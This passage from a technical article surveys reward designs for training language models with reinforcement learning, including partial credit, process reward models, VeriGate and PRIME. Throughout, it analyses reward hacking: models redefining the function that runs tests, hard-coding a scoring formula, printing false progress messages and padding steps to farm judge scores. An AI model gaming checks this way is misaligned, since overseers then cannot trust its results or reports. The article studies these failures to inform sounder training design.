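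Partial credit did produce many different scores. In groups where the scores were not all equal, 47% of programs scored between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether training on these scores made correct programs more likely. They took 392 problems for which a group contained no correct program and made one small update using the partial scores. The update hardly changed the probability of a known correct program. When they added a differently written correct program to the group, the update raised that probability noticeably more.

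The updates from individual programs often opposed each other. One problem required replacing each entry in a grid with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that worked with enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before it became too slow. Another program was closer to a full solution but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. Partial credit reinforced the brute-force program and discouraged the one that needed only a small repair.

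To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed programs into near misses and unhelpful approaches. In 57% of the 392 problems, at least one unhelpful program had a positive advantage while a near miss had a negative one. The percentage depends on the language model's judgement of what counts as a near miss, but the direct measurements of the updates support the same conclusion. Those measurements may also help explain why partial credit did so little against the loophole in Wong and colleagues' environment, since partial credit would have produced few of the correct programs that compete with a hack.

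Other comparisons of final performance had mixed results. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gave programs a sixth of the reward for passing all tests with small inputs and another sixth for each larger size they could handle. This made the signal smoother but did not increase the final share of problems solved. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained models to put the parts of a long document back in order. Partial credit and rewarding only a perfect order gave similar results on a Llama model, but partial credit did much better on a Qwen model. The paper suggests that training with the perfect-order reward may have been unstable because perfect orders were so rare.

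### Learning only the easier requirement

Partial credit can also draw a model towards answers that are half right. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain this with a simple model in which each possible answer has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the answer more likely. Training raises the number for an answer at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

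so a common answer with a moderate reward can gain faster than a rare answer with the best reward. Suppose an instruction has two requirements. At the start, the model meets only the easier one in 40% of attempts, both in 1% and neither in the rest. The table compares 0.5 points for each requirement with 1 point for meeting both.

| Answer | Starting probability | Rate with partial credit | Rate with all-or-nothing reward |
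|---|---|---|---|
| Meets only the easier requirement | 0.40 | +0.116 | −0.004 |
| Meets both | 0.01 | +0.008 | +0.010 |

Under partial credit, the half-right answer gains about 15 times as fast. As it takes over, the average reward approaches 0.5 and learning slows almost to a stop, because hardly any attempts produce a different answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

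In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on instructions with two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work.

Shang and colleagues also report the opposite case, in which one requirement was much easier at the start, but the model quickly learned both under partial credit and failed under the all-or-nothing reward. Their theory leaves out one disadvantage of all-or-nothing rewards because it assumes that training takes every possible answer into account, while real training samples only a few. If the model meets both requirements in 1% of attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing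 from those groups under an all-or-nothing reward.

### Giving rare successes more weight

Test suites are similarly imbalanced, because most of their tests are easy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, measured this with Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of programming problems. They counted a test as easy if over 80% of the model's programs passed it before any training. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy. A plain pass rate therefore mostly measures what the model can already do.

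Their method, VeRPO, recalculates the value of each test from the model's current attempts. If a share ρ of programs passes a test, its weight is

exp(−αρ) / (N(ρ) + δ)

The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, and α controls how much more. N(ρ) is a smoothed count of tests with similar pass rates, which keeps many easy tests from dominating. The small constant δ prevents division by nearly zero.

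Suppose 90% of programs pass each of eight tests, 50% pass a ninth and 10% pass a tenth. If α = 1 and only tests with the same pass rate count as similar, the eight easy tests together carry 21% of the total weight instead of 80%, and the hardest test carries 47% instead of 10%.

VeRPO adds an all-or-nothing reward for passing every test. In the main experiments, the model had up to four tries at each problem and saw the test results between tries. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

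| Training reward | Codeforces | Average of five test scores |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 31.6 | 51.5 |
| Plain pass rate | 29.4 | 50.7 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 35.2 | 51.7 |
| VeRPO's weights | 37.6 | 53.7 |
| VeRPO's all-or-nothing reward | 34.7 | 52.5 |
| VeRPO in full | 40.4 | 55.0 |

The plain pass rate did slightly worse than the all-or-nothing reward, much as in Li and colleagues' experiments. Weighting by difficulty helped on Codeforces, a set of competition problems, but hardly changed the average until VeRPO also corrected for the number of similar tests. Wang and colleagues emphasise VeRPO's 8.8-point gain over GRPO on Codeforces. About three of those points remain when VeRPO uses only its all-or-nothing reward, so they must come from its other changes, such as not dividing by the standard deviation. The weighted partial credit adds the other 5.8 points.

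These weights improve what the model learns from genuine attempts that fail, but they would not close the loophole in Wong and colleagues' environment. A program that replaces the tests appears to pass all of them, so it gets full credit however VeRPO weights them. Weighting could even give a shortcut that passes only the hardest test more credit than a plain pass rate would.

### Who reports the progress

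Some tasks have no ready-made external tests for intermediate stages. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) faced this problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write programs for 12 data competitions. Each program had to load data, train a model and save predictions. Without partial credit, a program that crashed at the last step would have scored no better than one that couldn't load the data.

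Before each program ran, a separate, frozen copy of the model added print statements to mark stages such as loading the data and training the model. A program that failed completely earned −10. A script searched the output for the printed messages and added 0.1 for each match, so five matches would raise the reward to −9.5. A program that produced a valid submission earned its competition score instead, usually between −1 and 1, so even a poor submission normally earned far more than a failure with partial credit.

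Yang and colleagues show results with and without partial credit for three tasks. On all three, partial credit made the average score rise and settle sooner. Without it, one training run on a plant disease task never produced a valid submission.

They warn against letting the agent write the announcements itself. Searching the output shows only that a line appeared, so the agent could print "loaded data" without loading anything. Training would reinforce the false report, because it earns the same 0.1 as a true one and is easier to produce. If repeated lines also counted, a program that printed a hundred of them and then crashed would earn 0, the same score as many valid submissions.

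The frozen copy gains nothing from false reports, because the reward never changes it. But the agent can still add its own announcements, because its program prints to the same output. The search would have to ignore those lines, for example by accepting only messages with a secret code that the copy adds after the agent has finished writing.

Partial credit for stages also doesn't penalize a valid submission that skips them. One task asked for the phrase in a tweet that conveys its sentiment. An agent trained on the competition score alone stopped using machine learning and instead wrote the scoring formula into its program and searched the test tweets for phrases that would score well. Under Yang and colleagues' scheme, such a program would still receive its full competition score, because the announcements count only when a submission fails.

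## Tying intermediate rewards to the final result

Yang and colleagues gave failed programs a starting score of −10, so a few bonuses of 0.1 could not lift a crashed program above a typical valid submission. Other designers reward steps only in certain attempts, phase out the step rewards, or keep retraining the model that assigns them. In each case, a check of the final result limits what the model being trained can gain from step scores alone.

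### Keeping step rewards smaller than success

Suppose success adds G to the reward for an attempt, and the intermediate rewards in any attempt add up to between L and U. The worst success earns G + L and the best failure earns U. Every success therefore earns more than every failure if

U − L < G

It is easy to accidentally break the rule that every correct solution should earn more than every wrong one. If a correct answer earns 1 and each approved step earns 0.05, a wrong solution with 30 approved steps earns 1.5, while a correct one with four earns 1.2. The rule holds only for solutions of up to 19 steps. If each rejected step also loses 0.05, the limit falls to nine steps. Step rewards for nine steps range from −0.45 to 0.45, so a correct solution earns at least 0.55 and a wrong one at most 0.45. Capping the total step reward, or rewarding the share of steps approved, keeps this range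 fixed at any length.

The rule ranks individual attempts, but training compares policies by how much they earn on average. If the bonus is capped at 0.9, a policy that always fails but collects the full bonus earns more than one that succeeds 80% of the time and collects no bonus. With a cap of 0.1, it would beat only policies that succeed less than 10% of the time. The rule also offers no protection when every attempt in a group has the same outcome, because GRPO magnifies whatever small differences in step rewards remain.

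Adding an outcome reward without limiting the step rewards may achieve nothing. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained a model on step scores from a fixed PRM, using the step-level version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*. Accuracy ended at 4.3%, about 37 percentage points lower than with outcome rewards alone, and the model stopped putting its final answers in the required box. With the outcome reward added, accuracy ended at 4.0%. If the model stopped boxing its answers in that run too, every attempt would have failed the check, and the outcome reward could not have favored one attempt over another.

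The same paper also used the PRM's scores as a baseline for the outcome reward instead of as a reward. A baseline that depends only on the text so far doesn't change which behaviour training favours on average, so training doesn't reward the model for raising it. Accuracy was within about two points of that with outcome rewards alone, so the PRM did no harm but had no measurable benefit.

### Paying for steps only after success

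An outcome gate satisfies the rule automatically. LexiHorizon's search bonus, for example, is multiplied by the grade of the answer, so a wrong answer earns nothing for any number of searches. In its simplest form, a gated reward is

outcome × (1 + step bonus)

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and the bonus is never negative.

The drawback is that failed attempts provide no guidance, so the gate rewards good steps only on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 66% of groups. In those groups, a solution with one slip near the end receives the same reward as one that was wrong from the start.

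*VeriGate* reverses the condition and uses step scores only when every attempt in the group fails. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and a program checks the final answers. What happens next depends on the results:

- If some answers are right and some are wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM.
- If all the answers are right, the group provides no reward signal and the PRM stays off.
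- If all the answers are wrong, the PRM scores every step of every solution.

In the last case, the value of step j is the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the solution:

c_j = r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_S

Each step's advantage is its value minus the average value of all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation of those values. Summing the later scores gives an early step credit for the good steps that follow it.

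Calling the PRM a "fallback" understates its role. Before training, the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, failed every attempt on 45.6% of the training problems from MATH. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, it still failed every attempt on 39.9% of them.

The table gives the smaller model's average score on six mathematics tests after training, calculated from the individual scores. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that corrects some of its biases and uses no PRM.

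| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answers only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step values, on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Adding the gate made the most difference, raising the average score by 16.7 points for the product of PRM scores and by 6.1 points for VeriGate's step values. VeriGate's gain over GRPO is much smaller, at 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the one with seven billion parameters. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative improvements on each test, which give great weight to tests with low starting scores. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one test, AMC. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't use step scores, achieved over half of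 that gain.

*VeriGate* also scored solutions with a second PRM that was not used in training. Solutions from the model trained on the product of PRM scores received 0.51 from the original PRM and 0.03 from the second. Solutions from the model trained with VeriGate received 0.20 and 0.14, so its improvement depended less on the particular PRM used in training. But both models gave the right answer less than 2% of the time in this comparison, so the better ratings did not come with more correct answers.

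PRMs are also least reliable where VeriGate relies on them. Their scores matched the correctness of answers fairly well on MATH problems, but much less well on harder problem sets, where many correct solutions received low scores. Each step's value is also still a sum of scores, so in a group of failures the values can favour padding. Suppose one failed solution has five sound steps that score 0.8 each, and another has 30 nearly empty steps that score 0.2 each. The first step has a value of 6 in the padded solution and 4 in the other, and the average step value is also higher in the padded solution (3.1 against 2.4). The smaller model's solutions were capped at 512 tokens, which would have limited such padding.

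*VeriGate* proves that its advantages don't change when the values of all steps in a group increase by the same amount or are multiplied by the same positive factor. A trick that every attempt already uses to the same degree therefore earns nothing extra. The proof does not cover a trick that only some attempts use, as happens when a hack first appears.

*PRPO* (2026) combines the two signals on every problem, without a gate. It normalises the step scores and shifts them all up or down according to how the attempt's outcome compares with the group average. Running the PRM on every problem made each training step take about 1.7 times as long.

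### Phasing out step rewards

A designer can instead use step rewards early in training, when the model still has much to learn from them, and remove them before it learns to exploit them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* tested this on a nine-billion-parameter model that edits film trailers. The model made eight attempts at each task. One language model graded the finished edit, and another gave each turn a score of 1, 0 or −1, averaged over three judgements. The advantage of a turn was

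outcome advantage + λ × step advantage

The step advantage is the turn's score minus the mean score for the same-numbered turn across all attempts, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. The size of the raw scores therefore doesn't determine how much they influence training. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, which gives each failure an outcome advantage of −0.94. If the judge approves the tenth turn in only one failed attempt and scores it 0 in the other seven attempts, the approved turn has a step advantage of 2.47. With λ = 0.5, its total advantage is +0.30, so training reinforces it even though the attempt failed. This is useful if the turn was good and the failure came later, but harmful if the turn only looked good.

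One run kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another continued from its twentieth update and lowered the weight along a curve:

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³ for update u between 20 and 30

The weight was 0.0625 at update 25 and zero from update 30 on. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, on 81 tasks from films that the model had not seen in training.

| | Before training | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Weight lowered to zero |
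|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Putting shots in order | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Trimming shots | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Adding sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Attempts stopped by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |

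(The figure of about 0.46 is calculated from the average for all tasks.)

With a fixed weight, the step reward rose while the outcome reward fell, and the model kept gathering evidence, often without ever delivering an edit. On the shot-choosing tasks, it scored about the same as selecting every shot would (0.478). This may be because the judge's instructions allow a score of 1 for a turn that uncovers new information relevant to the task, but give nothing for writing a valid file by itself. Looking at one more clip could therefore score higher than handing in the result.

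Lowering the weight removed most of this problem, though the model still hit a limit about 20 times as often as with the outcome reward alone. The combined reward's advantage comes mainly from the tasks that involve sound and transitions. On the other three kinds of task, it averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the outcome reward alone. The sound and transition tasks are also the longest, and the judge rated 36% of the untrained model's turns on them as bad, compared with 9% to 12% on the others. An outcome reward treats all the turns in an attempt alike, so step scores help more when an attempt mixes good and bad turns.

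Each figure comes from a single training run tested four times, so the repeats do not show how much results vary between training runs. The researchers chose when to lower the weight after seeing the outcome reward fall in the fixed-weight run. A developer with a new task would have to watch for the same fall, which requires an outcome measure that the model is not already gaming. In this study, a language model supplied the entire outcome score for the tasks with the largest gain.

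### Learning step rewards from outcomes

If a PRM stays fixed, a solver that finds a weakness in it can exploit that weakness for the rest of training. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) retrain the PRM alongside the solver. Collecting new step labels for every update would be too expensive, so their method, PRIME, trains the PRM only on whether each final answer was right. PRIME gets step scores from these outcome labels using a technique from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024).

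The PRM is a language model that begins as a copy of the solver. A second copy, the reference model, never changes. The reward for token t is

r_t = β × log [ P_PRM(token t | earlier text) / P_ref(token t | earlier text) ]

With β = 0.05, a token gets a reward of 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.035 if the PRM assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does. If the PRM assigns it a quarter of the reference model's probability, the reward is about −0.069. The two models are identical at the start, so every token's reward is zero.

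Training adds up the rewards for all the tokens in an answer and converts the total to a probability that the answer is right. The update then raises the total if the answer was right and lowers it if the answer was wrong. The tokens have no individual labels, but many answers share phrases and steps, and those that appear mostly in right answers end up with higher rewards. Cui and colleagues show that the running total at any point equals a kind of average of the totals for the reference model's possible continuations, weighted toward the best ones. Each token's reward is the change in this estimate, which makes it a progress reward.

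Each update of the solver follows the same sequence:

1. The solver writes four answers to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the answers, and the method drops problems that are too easy or too hard.
3. The PRM scores every token and then learns from the results of the checks.
4. The solver learns from the sum of two advantages, one from the token rewards and one from the outcome.

Retraining makes a weakness harder to exploit because the solver's new tricks soon appear in the PRM's training data. If a certain phrase earns reward, the solver will use it in more wrong answers, and the PRM will learn to score it lower. Cui and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the PRM could tell right answers from wrong ones. A fixed PRM's accuracy started high and fell during training, while the accuracy of retrained PRMs rose. A PRM first trained on 500,000 additional examples led to worse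 results than one that started as a copy of the solver. Cui and colleagues suspect that the extra examples differed too much from what the solver wrote.

The next table shows average accuracy on seven math and programming tests after 240 updates. The model started at 28.8%. REINFORCE, the simplest of the four methods, doesn't compare an attempt with anything else.

| Training method | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
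|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| REINFORCE | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 36.1% | 37.8% |

PRIME helped with every method, but the gain with GRPO was less than half the gain with RLOO, and GRPO with PRIME scored lower on two of the seven tests. With RLOO, PRIME needed 40% as many updates to reach the same outcome reward during training. Each update took 28% longer, so training was about twice as fast overall. When training began from a model without prior fine-tuning, progress levelled off after about 50 updates, possibly because the answers became less varied.

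Cui and colleagues describe the token rewards as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. That guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of an attempt, and here it isn't. The token rewards add up to the PRM's score for the whole answer, so the solver can earn more reward by raising that score as well as by answering correctly. The score also has no fixed upper limit, so PRIME does not satisfy the rule that every success must outrank every failure. PRIME depends on correcting the PRM faster than the solver can exploit it.

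*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that token rewards of this kind fit the training data well but often generalise poorly. Retraining on the solver's latest answers reduces this problem, because the PRM then only needs to be accurate on answers like those it has just seen. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as applicable only when the outcome is a simple success or failure. Its own method learns from which of two attempts was better, so it can use graded outcomes. However, Cui and colleagues did use a graded outcome for programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed.

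PRIME also needs a check of every final answer. In PURE, Cheng and colleagues prevented one kind of hack by checking answers to only a tenth of the problems. Training with no known answers at all is unlikely to work. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained a small model with each of three fixed PRMs and no answer labels, and accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within 40 updates each time.

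### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it limits | What it needs | What a model can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on step rewards | The most a failure can earn | A cap smaller than the reward for success | Padding among attempts with the same outcome |
| Step rewards only for successes | Step rewards for failures, to zero | A model that sometimes succeeds | Padding in successful attempts |
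| *VeriGate* | The PRM's influence, to groups with no success | A PRM that is reliable on hard problems | Padding and favoured wording when all attempts fail |
| Weight lowered to zero | How long step rewards count | A way to tell when gaming begins | Step scores before the cut-off, and habits that outlast it |
| PRIME | How long a weakness in the PRM lasts | A check of every answer | Weaknesses that the PRM has not yet unlearned |
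| PRM as baseline only | The PRM's effect on what training favours | A PRM | Nothing in the PRM's scores |

A developer could combine several of these designs, for instance by capping step rewards and lowering their weight over time. Caps and gates are the easiest to add because they need no further training or monitoring. They suit tasks that the model already solves fairly often. For tasks that it almost never solves, only a design that rewards failed attempts can help, but this gives the model more opportunity to game the step scores.

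### When the check of the result is wrong

None of these designs corrects a faulty outcome check. In Wong and colleagues' programming environment, a model could get full marks for a wrong program by redefining the function that ran the tests. A cap on step rewards would guarantee that this program scored higher than every honest failure. A gate that rewards steps only after success would reward this program's steps too.

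VeriGate would switch the PRM off for such a program. If one of eight attempts cheats and the other seven fail without cheating, the group appears to contain both successes and failures, so VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO, which gives the cheating attempt an advantage of about 2.6. A PRM might have given a low score to the line that redefined the tests, but that score would not count. Lowering the weight of step rewards to zero has a similar effect, because later updates rely on the outcome check alone.

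PRIME could make the problem worse. Its PRM is trained on results from the same check, so if programs that redefine the tests always pass, the PRM will learn that the tokens redefining them predict success and will reward those tokens directly, in addition to the reward for passing. Retraining cannot correct this, because each new label has the same error. MONA avoids part of the problem because it does not reward earlier steps for later results, but it doesn't help when the model can exploit the check in a single step.
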